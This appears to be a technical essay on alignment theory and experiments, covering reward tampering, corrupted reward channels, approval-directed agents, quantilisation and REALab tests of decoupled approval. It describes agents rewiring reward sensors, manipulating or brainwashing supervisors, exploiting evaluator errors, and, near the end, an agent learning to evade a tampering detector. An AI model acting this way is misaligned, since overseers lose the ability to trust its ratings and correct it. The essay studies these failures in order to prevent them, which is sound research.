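An uninfluenceable learner has no reason to bias the answer, but it may still have a reason to get it. In the tray example, asking honestly raises the expected score from 20 to 25, so the robot would give up as many as 5 points to get an answer.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies how much an agent benefits from learning about its own values before acting. The supervisor's comfort affects that calculation for the robot only if the candidate utility functions include it.

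Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. Their result allows this, because interrogation could make the data more informative. They think the agent's desire for information is often good, since it leads the agent to learn its task. They also think that an agent planning for several possible reward functions may be more careful about side effects, but neither benefit rules out the interrogation.

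### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the ordinary reward signal but have the agent treat it as evidence about the right utility function. They prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as a reward-maximising agent does.

Their chess example shows why. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and can also fix its reward sensor at any reading. It considers two utility functions, both of which score the neutral position 0. The true function, to which it gives probability 2/3, scores a loss −1, and a perverse function, to which it gives probability 1/3, scores a loss +1. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at +1, only the perverse function fits the evidence. The agent then becomes certain of that function and values the loss at +1, so it prefers losing.

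The remedy is to let the agent take an action only if two predictions about reward match in every state the action might lead to. One is the reward its sensor will show, and the other is the reward the right utility function would give, according to the agent's current beliefs. The predictions agree while the sensor works. If the agent has fixed the sensor at +1, they differ, because the agent is certain of the reading but still unsure of the true value. The rule compares only these predictions, so the designer doesn't have to list forms of tampering.

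For permitted actions, the agent expects the reward evidence to leave its beliefs about values unchanged on average, as conservation of expected ethics requires. The reward therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and the agent rates each state by its present beliefs. A loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives.

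Everitt and Hutter also tried the design in a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which its sensor showed the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the agent's two predictions agree wherever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general. Some tampering passes the test, such as fixing the chess agent's sensor at 0, though the agent gains nothing by it. The model also assumes that the person's reward matches the true utility before any tampering, so it does not cover a supervisor who is mistaken even without tampering.

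### When the reward channel is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a limit on what any agent can achieve by learning from rewards alone. In its model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it misses by not following the best policy. If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

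Two imaginary warehouses illustrate the proof. In both, the box reads 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B. The readings are correct in one warehouse but reversed in the other, where plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 1. The robot receives the same readings in both and must behave the same way. If it always picks A, it loses one point in the reversed warehouse. Choosing at random loses half a point on average in each, and no policy can do better than that in both.

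Designers can avoid the theorem's result by limiting the possible corruption and giving the agent richer data. In ordinary RL, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other data to contradict a rewired box. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, a supervisor far from the box might rate a description of rewiring it. Researchers later based a training algorithm, decoupled approval, on this idea.

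Suppose at most *q* states give corrupt reports. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state's reward is reported either by a state known to be safe or by more than 2*q* states. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward. Under these conditions, the agent can also bring its average regret per step towards zero.

The guarantee depends on the limit *q*. If the robot can permanently change the supervisor's mind, every later state contains a persuaded supervisor, and the corrupt reports may outnumber the honest ones.

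For agents that have only ordinary rewards, the paper proposes *quantilisation*, choosing at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose 40 states exceed a threshold of 0.9 and at most 4 of them are corrupt. A random choice earns an average true reward of at least 0.9 × 36/40 = 0.81, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in a corrupt state worth nothing. The paper leaves open whether combining quantilisation with decoupled feedback would give a stronger bound when the conditions for learning the true rewards almost hold.

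### An agent inside its own utility function

Demski's 2017 post describes a case in which an agent with a fixed utility function still has something to manipulate. Suppose an AI's utility function is defined by what an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition* has roughly this form. The AI can't simulate the whole society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide. It is *logically uncertain* about its own utility function, meaning that the definition determines the answer but the AI can't complete the calculation.

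Now suppose the members of the ideal society work out that they are part of a thought experiment meant to guide decisions in the real world. To understand that world, they simulate it, including an exact copy of the AI. Demski assumes for the sake of argument that this copy could break out and take control of the society's deliberations. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs as the real AI, so it does whatever the real AI does. If the real AI chooses to break out of any simulation it may be in, the copy takes over the society and can make it approve of something very easy to achieve, which would change the real AI's goal without physically altering the AI.

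One could try to specify a society that never builds such copies, but Demski would rather not have the AI's safety depend on what imaginary people do. He suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choice has on its estimate of its utility function and consider only the choice's effects on the real world. This is a form of *indifference*, like that of the change-ignoring agent. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes something similar for ordinary value learners, which would predict updates to their values with a model that leaves out their own influence and need not be accurate.

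Demski noticed that his solution also resembles *causal decision theory*, which rates an action only by what it causes. The real AI's choice does not cause the imaginary society's verdict, although the two are connected through the copy. A causal reasoner would therefore treat the verdict as fixed and see no gain in breaking out, while an agent that counted the connection as a form of control would see a gain.

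Causal reasoning alone would not protect the warehouse supervisor from manipulation. Persuading the supervisor causes the answer to change, so a robot that reasons causally would still count the benefit of the new answer. To remove that incentive, the designer has to make the robot indifferent to its influence on the supervisor's answer, or make it correctly judge how much evidence an answer provides after the robot has influenced it.

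## Theory: choosing the action an overseer approves of

The designer of a value learner has to decide how much weight to give a supervisor's answer once the learner has influenced it. An approval-directed agent only has to predict how its overseer would judge each action it could take next, so it doesn't need a theory of what people value in general.

### How Arthur chooses

In the easiest version of Christiano's design, Arthur, the agent, has a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, Arthur asks the system what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh, the overseer, would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

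Christiano concedes in his Arbital essay that this limits what Arthur can do. Arthur acts only on decisions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the ability of the weaker one limits how good those decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Hugh still gains by delegating, because the ratings are hypothetical. He can oversee many agents at once without spending any time on them, and the imagined Hugh can think for longer than the real one could, with computers and assistants to help. He can also rate small internal steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and a program that makes billions of these decisions well may play much better than Hugh does.

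How Hugh rates actions also matters. Suppose Arthur wants to cross a bridge and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance it will collapse, but believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so he crosses. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If he gives a detour around a safe bridge 0.995, for example, and still gives 0 for driving onto an unsafe one, the detour becomes the better choice. He can also rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

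Rating an action requires less knowledge than rating a possible future. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the AI knows, not where it actually is. By contrast, an overseer rating whole futures might have to evaluate billions of years of history in worlds unlike our own.

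Christiano later described a version that engineers could train. Most of the time, the system carries out the action its network proposes. Occasionally, it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with the help of automated assistants. Training adjusts the network to propose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. The operator judges a description of an action that has not happened, so the action's effects can't change the score.

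### Two features and what each one blocks

This procedure has two features that are easy to confuse. It rates each action on its own, which Demski emphasises, and it gets the rating before the plan can change the overseer's mind, which Byrnes emphasises.

In the tray-sorting example, each plan counts as one action, so rating actions separately makes no difference, and the timing of the rating determines what the robot does. At the end of the shift, the supervisor would give persuasion 90 and work 70, so a robot that maximises the later rating persuades the supervisor that empty trays are fine. Before the shift, a supervisor who has heard the whole plan would give persuasion 5 and work 70, so a robot that maximises the present rating sorts trays.

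It does make a difference if the shift has two parts. Suppose the robot can spend the morning either sorting trays or giving the supervisor a talk about why empty trays are fine. The supervisor always rates sorting at 70 (these numbers are again invented). Before hearing the talk, they would rate giving it at 60, as a mostly harmless use of a morning. After hearing it, they would rate giving it at 90 and an idle afternoon at 95.

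| What the robot maximises in the morning | Sort all day | Talk, then idle |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratings added together, each from the supervisor after the action | 70 + 70 = 140 | 90 + 95 = 185 |
| Both ratings added together, each from the supervisor just before the action | 70 + 70 = 140 | 60 + 95 = 155 |
| The morning rating alone, from the supervisor after the action | 70 | 90 |
| The morning rating alone, from the supervisor before the action | 70 | 60 |
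| One rating of the whole plan, from the supervisor before the shift | 70 | 5 |

If the supervisor rates one step at a time, the robot sorts trays only if it both considers the morning alone and uses the rating the supervisor would give beforehand. If it adds up ratings instead, it will accept a poor one in the morning to get a better one in the afternoon, even if the supervisor always rates actions in advance. If it ignores the afternoon but the morning rating comes after the talk, it will still give the talk.

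The last row shows another way to get the same result, which is to have the supervisor rate the complete plan in advance. The robot can then safely plan ahead, because the same unpersuaded person judges both halves of the day. This method is the closest parallel to the observation-utility agent, which scores every future state with the program that is in the box when it chooses. It also requires much more of the supervisor, who has to understand a whole plan.

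Rating single steps removes the robot's reason to seek influence over later ratings, but the robot can still influence them. If the supervisor had thought the talk sounded useful and rated it at 75, the robot would have given it. The talk would have persuaded the supervisor to rate idling at 95 that afternoon, and the robot would have idled and sorted no trays, without having planned any of this.

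An approval-directed agent can still act with foresight, because Hugh can rate an action highly for what he expects it to lead to. *MONA* (2025) turned this idea into a training method, which researchers have tested. The method adds to each reward the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent's foresight then comes from a person's understanding of the future rather than from its own search for ways to raise later scores.

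### When ratings arrive later

The supervisor can't rate every action in advance, so a designer may want the agent to learn from ratings given afterwards. In the hardest case Christiano considers, the agent, Arthur, can learn only from examples. Arthur keeps a model of the ratings that the supervisor, Hugh, has entered and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh may later rate any past action, and Arthur then updates the model.

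If Arthur is clever enough, it will learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh eventually types in. AIXI would then try to control what Hugh types. Christiano argues that Arthur will not try to do this, because it only compares the predicted ratings of the actions available now and gets no credit for changing the ratings. He thought this design "quite a lot better than AIXI", but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

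His caution is reasonable, because this version uses the ratings of a later Hugh. Arthur's own conduct may influence that later Hugh, so, as Christiano notes, the prediction depends partly on what Arthur expects to do. Someone else may also enter the ratings. Suppose a burglar wants the warehouse robot to unlock the door at night. If the robot expects the burglar to enter a rating of 100 for unlocking the door, it unlocks the door, which lets the burglar in to enter the rating. The robot has then accurately predicted a rating from the wrong person, without scheming to bring this about.

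The same difficulty affects hindsight, one of the resources that Christiano would give the imagined Hugh. An overseer who has seen an action's results can judge it more accurately, but those results may include a change in the overseer's own opinions. Hindsight is therefore safe only if the action could not have influenced the person rating it.

### What the design gains

Whether an approval-directed agent's pointer to value is stable depends on the overseer. Hugh, the overseer, decides whether Arthur, the agent, stays approval-directed, because he can approve or disapprove of any action that would change how Arthur makes decisions. Arthur could replace Hugh with a wiser overseer if Hugh approved. Christiano considers it an advantage that the overseer can change while the overseer's values stay the same.

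An approval-directed robot would accept the operators' corrected program, unlike the change-considering robot, and would not take wire from the receiver that collects updates, unlike the change-ignoring robot. This assumes it correctly predicts that the supervisor would prefer these choices. It would also not forcefully interrogate the supervisor to learn their preferences, something the theory of uninfluenceable learning permits. Christiano gives a more extreme case, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to extract all the information in it. He thinks even a system with a crude understanding of people could predict that the user would object.

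Christiano also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. In *Act based agents*, he compares the correct interpretation of human preferences to a point in the middle of a huge crater. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater asks the user what to do and doesn't manipulate them, and this behaviour eventually leads it to the middle.

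Christiano mentions one exception. If a designer accidentally specifies a different intelligent overseer instead of Hugh, that overseer would have a reason to approve only actions that look sensible to Hugh, so that Hugh never corrects the error. He considers this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh probably wouldn't describe anyone in particular.

These advantages depend on Arthur predicting Hugh's judgments roughly correctly for the actions Arthur considers. An approval-directed agent can mispredict Hugh's judgment of an action, or correctly predict a judgment that Hugh bases on a misunderstanding of the action.

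### When the overseer does not know enough

Suppose the tray robot describes the persuasion plan as "sort three trays, then discuss sorting standards with the supervisor". The supervisor thinks this sounds conscientious and rates it at 80. Work still gets 70, so the robot carries out the persuasion plan. It chooses the wrong plan because the description gave the supervisor the wrong idea of what the plan involved. This happens even though both features of the design are in place, since the supervisor has not yet heard any of the robot's arguments and the robot has given no weight to later ratings.

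*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas, includes the general objection that approval may encourage an agent only to appear to do what its operator wants. Christiano calls the task of giving the overseer enough knowledge to judge an action *informed oversight*. His example is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not know which messages are dangerous, because access to the agent's data doesn't give the overseer the agent's understanding of it. The overseer needs to know the relevant facts that the agent knows, but not everything about how the agent works.

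The supervisor's ignorance can cause harm even if the agent conceals nothing. Suppose the robot's model predicts that a new kind of tray will crack if it is stacked, but the supervisor has no way to know this. The supervisor would rate stacking highly, so the robot stacks the trays and they crack. The robot had the information to avoid this, but its rule gives it no reason to use that information on the supervisor's behalf.

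One proposed remedy is to reward explanations. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's suggestion of training an agent to produce both an action and an explanation, and to maximise the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. But a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating, and the agent then has a reason not to give one.

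The size of the reward for explaining therefore matters. Suppose a full explanation earns the tray robot a bonus of *b* points and a misleading one earns nothing. Work with a full explanation is then worth 70 + *b* and disguised persuasion is worth 80, so the robot will work if the bonus is above 10. But a misleading explanation can contain a lot of accurate detail. If it earns nine-tenths of the bonus, disguised persuasion is worth 80 + 0.9*b*, and the robot will work only if the bonus is above 100. A bonus that large would matter more than the ratings, and the robot might begin to choose actions because they are easy to explain. The method also needs a measure that can detect what an explanation leaves out, and finding one is most of the original problem.

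Christiano's trainable version gives the operator a second system that looks for faults in the first one's proposals. It could point out, for example, that "discuss sorting standards" takes up most of the shift. This helps if the second system detects the omission and can demonstrate it to the operator. He had earlier proposed a slightly less intelligent filter to screen the systems' messages before the operator read them, but dropped it after concluding that the systems might find ways to communicate with the filter. He wrote that this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

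### Errors in the learned overseer

A human overseer can't rate every plan an agent considers. Byrnes points out that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, which adds up to millions a year, and that useful AI systems might require billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI's plans would also be expressed in terms of its own world model, which people may be unable to read. A practical approval-directed agent therefore needs a learned substitute for its overseer. The first of Byrnes's two open problems, which he takes from Demski, is how to get this substitute and what happens when it disagrees with the overseer.

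Some disagreements would do little harm. If the learned supervisor rated every plan five points too high, the robot would still choose the same one. A rare but very large error is more dangerous because the robot is searching for high ratings. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is useless but mistakenly gets the maximum rating from the learned supervisor. If the robot considers ten plans chosen at random, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering such a plan. If it considers 10,000, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. The robot will then choose the useless plan, because nothing else has a higher rating. Statisticians and decision theorists call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, because the option with the highest estimated value is often one whose value has been overestimated.

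In 2022, Turner used this effect to argue against approval-directed agents in general. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, he behaves well in either case. But the son who cares about her evaluations notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves time near the teacher, so he spends less time on his work and more in the gym. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds stranger errors in her evaluations, and eventually discovers a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million.

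Nobody tampers with anything in this story. The mother may never see the scribbles, and her son may use only his original model of her. Turner argues that an agent whose goal is a high evaluation has a reason to look for inputs that fool the evaluator, whoever the evaluator is. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator were somewhat more intelligent.

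The argument applies equally to an observation-utility agent that searches all possible plans for the one its present utility function scores highest. Approval direction may even have an advantage here, because it searches over single actions, which are far fewer than long plans. Turner accepts that the problem should be mild if an agent has only a few simple actions available. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a capable agent to find actions that exploit the evaluator.

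Turner would rather build agents that resemble the boy who cares about working hard. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that such an agent's values guide its search for plans but aren't the target of that search. The boy thinks of a few plans that would help him learn and picks a good one. He would avoid a line of thought if he realised it would confuse him about what learning is, because he would then learn less. His values therefore don't have to be robust against a deliberate search for plans that exploit their flaws.

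Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this moves the difficulty to the process that gives the boy his values. The mother might accidentally raise a son who values challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses as his grades fall. Similarly, an AI might come to value pictures of diamonds because its trainers once rewarded it for a picture they mistook for a real diamond. It would then use all its intelligence to pursue pictures. Considering only two or three plans would not make an agent safe, since its safety also depends on how it came up with those plans. Shah also argued that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

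Turner's objection is convincing for an idealised agent that searches a huge set of actions with a fixed, learned overseer. It is less decisive for a system that searches more narrowly or whose overseer improves as the system does. The objection also limits how much reassurance we can take from Christiano's crater. An apathetic Hugh makes moderate errors about many actions, and the resulting agent is merely careless. A learned Hugh that is accurate almost everywhere may be worse if its few errors are extreme and the agent searches widely enough to find one.

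### Actions that work on the person rating them

Some descriptions might brainwash the overseer rather than just mislead him. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined an unlimited computer that simulates Hugh once for every possible action. Each simulated Hugh reads a description of one action and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The reader expected this search to find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

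Another participant answered that the search would find such a sequence only if Hugh rated whole sequences, whereas Arthur considers one action at a time. The sequence would also not have to do anything bad when Arthur carried it out, because it would take effect when Hugh read the description. This reply narrows the problem, but if a single action can include a long message, its description can still contain an argument, a threat or a trick. The action's consequences don't affect the present Hugh, but he has to read the description to rate the action, and reading it can change his mind.

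If Hugh is simulated or learned, the reading would harm no real person, but the agent would still take an action whose only merit was its effect on the simulation. When the system sends a proposal to a human operator, the proposal could also harm the operator. Christiano distinguished manipulation that the operator can recover from, such as a lie that a critic can rebut, from manipulation that leaves no opportunity for a rebuttal. The second kind might include a threat, or an attack on the operator's computer that registers approval before the operator has consulted anyone. He was unsure how well his scheme would withstand such attacks from systems much more intelligent than their users.

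Hugh's opinions may also change without Arthur's influence. The design uses what Hugh would say after reflection, and a person who reflects for a very long time might lose interest in the real world or become convinced that he is in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers a short period of reflection under normal conditions, such as a few hours at a desk. This makes Hugh's verdict easier to predict but gives him less time to understand a difficult proposal.

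### The limits of the overseer's foresight

The second open problem that Byrnes takes from Demski is that approval may make an agent much less capable. An agent that plans to win a person's approval later can show them the finished result. An approval-directed agent instead consults an imitation of the person while making decisions, so the imitation has to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing advanced nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The current supervisor doesn't know what this means, so a faithful imitation of them can't judge whether it is worth exploring.

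Christiano illustrates the same choice with a machine that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with an incomprehensible argument from physics. The operators can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and give up many useful possibilities. Neither option is attractive if a competitor's system simply plans ahead and builds the accelerator.

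His answer is to make the overseer more capable. In *bootstrapping*, Hugh thinks for a long time so that he can oversee an agent slightly more intelligent than himself. With that agent as an adviser, he can then oversee a more intelligent one. According to *Act based agents*, users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, but they don't have to be as fast. It may be acceptable for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds.

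*Iterated amplification* turns this into a training method. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as building up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones. For example, a supervisor who can't evaluate a plan for rearranging a warehouse could ask one copy of the current AI system whether the new shelves can bear the load, ask another how far each cart will travel, and so on, then combine the answers into a rating. Engineers train a new system to produce such ratings on its own. The supervisor can then use copies of the new system to rate harder plans.

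The method depends on dividing every hard question into parts that people can handle, and on each new system copying its teachers faithfully. If the copies miss something in one round, the supervisor still relies on them in the next. Demski thinks keeping people at the centre may help safety, but expects it to limit what the method can achieve. A powerful network might predict the world using concepts that no person has, and a process in which people have to understand every step could not use those concepts.

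Byrnes is more sceptical and doesn't think any of these algorithms would work very well. He expects systems built this way to be too weak to make much difference to the problem that concerns him, which is that somebody will eventually create a superintelligent AI. Part of his reasoning, given in a separate post, is that imitation can't teach a machine to keep learning new things as a human inventor does. He still values the idea of approval direction, but looks to human pride rather than amplification for a hint of how a mind might implement it.

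Byrnes also refers readers to earlier criticism by Yudkowsky. One commenter answered that a language model had recently appeared to solve an open mathematical problem, so Yudkowsky's argument might rule out too much. Or it might show only that amplified systems would not stay aligned as they became superintelligent. The commenter also proposed rewarding an AI for explanations that a simulated person understands. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar concept is either nonsense, in which case the person should reject the plan, or built from other concepts that may be easier to explain. This is plausible for a concept built in a few steps. It is less helpful if the explanation would take a person years to follow, or if the concept comes from patterns in more data than anyone could read.

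### Whether approval direction is another form of maximisation

Another reader of Christiano's essay objected that an agent that goes through every action and picks the one with the highest predicted rating seems to be pursuing a goal after all. In one sense it is, since Arthur maximises a number, but any policy maximises some utility function over histories, so this doesn't distinguish Arthur from other agents. What the number measures and how hard the agent searches for a high one matter more. Arthur's number measures how the present Hugh would rate a single action, so Arthur gains nothing by gathering resources for later or by avoiding being switched off. Arthur does gain by finding an action that Hugh overrates, which is the problem Turner raises.

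Goals might also enter through the prediction of Hugh's ratings. If Arthur performs a calculation because it will make the prediction more accurate, then Arthur has accuracy as a goal, although it was not supposed to have any goals. A predictor with that goal might, for example, try to take over other computers to get more processing power. Christiano suggests making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Such an agent would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of searching for an action that he overrates, even if he would mistakenly approve of the action it found.

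This can't continue down to the lowest level. A computer moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction, and working out whether Hugh would approve of the move requires moving more numbers. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs have the same limit. At the lowest level, both kinds of agent follow rules that a person or a learning process selected because they tend to produce the right behaviour.

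It is much harder to get this internal structure from training. An agent that gets Hugh's approval in every test may have learned to seek something else. In 2014, Christiano thought that a search which treats agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour probably could not produce approval-directed ones. He later came to think that powerful black-box methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, probably could. One of his three main concerns, and probably the most important, had been whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. The definition of the idealised agent does not answer that question for a trained network.

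### Choosing at random among well-rated options

If the danger comes from searching too hard for a high rating, a designer can make the agent search less hard. Quantilisation, which also appears in the theory of corrupted rewards, does this by choosing at random among good options. In the version relevant here, the agent starts with a *safe distribution*, a source of options that are rarely catastrophic, though many may be mediocre. It then picks at random from the best-rated fraction *q* of these options.

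Suppose the tray robot has 1,000 ordinary plans, and the learned supervisor disastrously overrates one of them. An agent that takes the highest-rated plan will choose that one every time, while an agent that picks at random from the top 100 will choose it 1 per cent of the time. In general, if a proportion *c* of the safe distribution is catastrophic and the agent samples from the top-rated proportion *q*, the risk is at most *c*/*q*, which here is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. However, the robot usually does not choose the best plan.

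Somebody still has to supply the safe distribution and the ratings. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski proposes that the system learn both, and that people be able to correct how it learns them. The quantiliser now chooses among question-answering systems instead of plans. People provide an initial safe distribution over these systems and an initial scoring rule, and the quantiliser picks from those that score well. The procedure then asks one of the chosen systems for a better scoring rule and another for a better safe distribution, and uses these in the next round. No system evaluates itself. In the ideal version, this continues until another round would change nothing.

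People can give feedback on how a system reaches its answers as well as on the answers. They might examine a system's workings and label a step as bad because it searches for ways to manipulate the supervisor. Later systems are meant to generalise from such labels to similar steps, and also to penalise systems that fail to object to them. The first round takes human feedback literally, so people always have some control over the result. Later rounds may interpret the feedback more intelligently, for instance by recognising that a tired supervisor pressed the wrong button.

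With this change, an approval-directed agent would no longer take whichever option its evaluator rates highest, and the evaluator would itself be open to correction. The system could also adopt a way of reasoning that people had not thought of themselves, if it met the standards the system had learned from them. Iterated amplification might limit the system to reasoning that people had already thought of.

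Demski found serious problems with his own proposal. The risks from each round of quantilisation add up. If every round carries a 1 per cent risk, the bound after ten rounds is 10 per cent, and after a hundred rounds it guarantees nothing. The total could stay low if each round made the next one safer. If the risk halved each time, for example, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Demski hoped for an argument of this sort but did not see how to show that the risk would fall fast enough.

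Random choice is also more dangerous when the options are evaluators, because a poor scoring rule selects poor systems, which then supply the scoring rules for later rounds, whereas a mediocre plan only wastes a shift. Many sets of values may also be as consistent and self-preserving as the intended ones. If the share of catastrophic systems in the safe distribution, *c*, is greater than the narrow fraction the quantiliser needs to select, *q*, the bound guarantees nothing. Demski later suggested starting from a system people already trust, considering only small changes to it, and stopping when no change is clearly an improvement. This would still require a measure of closeness that does not count a quiet reversal of the system's values as a small change.

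Shah questioned the point of accepting feedback at every level, since people find it hard to judge even a rule for judging rules. Demski replied that people would not have to give feedback at every level, because a system might learn what manipulation looks like from a few levels and apply the lesson to the rest. He had developed the idea because attempts to prevent wireheading kept moving the same problem up a level. Shah preferred a method that people can repair when it stops working. An AI could act freely only in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe routine everywhere else. People would extend the list over time. If the list was too short, the AI would fail to complete a task, and people would notice. Demski worried that even a system slightly more intelligent than any human, with slightly wrong values, could influence the people who were supposed to repair it.

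## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Researchers can build a small simulated world where the agent is able to tamper with the score it receives, and record the true score without showing it to the agent. If the received score rises while the true score falls, an ordinary learning algorithm has produced the behaviour that theory predicts for an ideal planner.

An early example is *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners. One tile in its grid lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because the programmer has reduced tampering to a single step. Later experiments made tampering less obvious and compared several designs in the same world.

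### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world in which tampering happens through ordinary physics. The agent moves through rooms collecting apples, and no protected channel carries its reward. Instead, the simulator stores the feedback in a *register*, a pair of blocks, called the base and the offset, whose distance apart represents a number. To write a new number, the simulator moves the offset block to a position measured from where the base block originally stood.

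If the agent pushes the offset block, it corrupts one reading, because the next write puts the block back. This represents a momentary error in what a user reports. Pushing the base block corrupts every later reading, which represents a lasting change in the user's preferences.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ends the episode. An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them away. Another agent learned from advice about the value of each action and maximised that advice one step at a time. It gathered apples until its route brought it beside a register, then picked up the register.

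Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the number the simulator writes and the number the agent reads. This measure can't distinguish deliberate interference from a clumsy collision, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a form of approval direction. At each step, the agent's policy π supplies two actions for the current state *s*, drawn independently. The agent carries out the first, *a*, and asks the overseer to rate the second, *k*. If *d* is the rating that arrives, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

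α × *d* × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*),

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The rating therefore affects only the action the agent asked about.

In an invented example, the tray-sorting robot is equally likely to sort trays or rewire the box. The supervisor's true ratings are 70 for sorting and 0 for rewiring, and rewiring adds 100 to the next rating.

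| Action the robot asks about | Rating if it always asks about the action it takes | Average rating if it draws the two independently |
|---|---|---|
| Sort trays | 70 | 70 + 50 = 120 |
| Rewire the box | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

With independent draws, the robot rewires the box half the time no matter which action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 50 on average and sorting keeps its 70-point lead.

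Uesato and colleagues assume in their proof that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the agent asks about. They call this *additive query-independent corruption*. Under this assumption, the average change to the network is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. They also assume that the overseer's ratings correctly reflect each action's long-term consequences.

Uesato and colleagues consider the corruption assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise their own ratings. If rewiring added 200 points only to ratings of rewiring, a robot that rewired half the time would see an average rating of 100 for rewiring and 70 for sorting. If the robot rewired a tenth of the time, the average for rewiring would be only 20. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling might still work while such actions are rare.

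One version of the algorithm uses policy gradients and another uses Q-learning. The Q-learning version needs a correction because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and requests ratings for tampering more often, so the inflated ratings go disproportionately to tampering. The correction makes smaller updates for actions the agent often requests ratings for. In a world with two actions, the agent preferred the right one more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 without it.

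### Results in the block world

One of the comparison agents in Unlock Door had a reward that did not pass through the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, which gives a baseline for accidental corruption. The ordinary approval agents asked about the action they took.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outside the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
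| Ordinary reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came with the change from long-term reward to approval of single steps, and decoupling accounted for the rest. The ordinary approval agents tampered when they came across a register on the way to the apples, but had no reason to seek one out.

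When the researchers tested the detector on a separate agent trained on ordinary reward, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning between the blocks and moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

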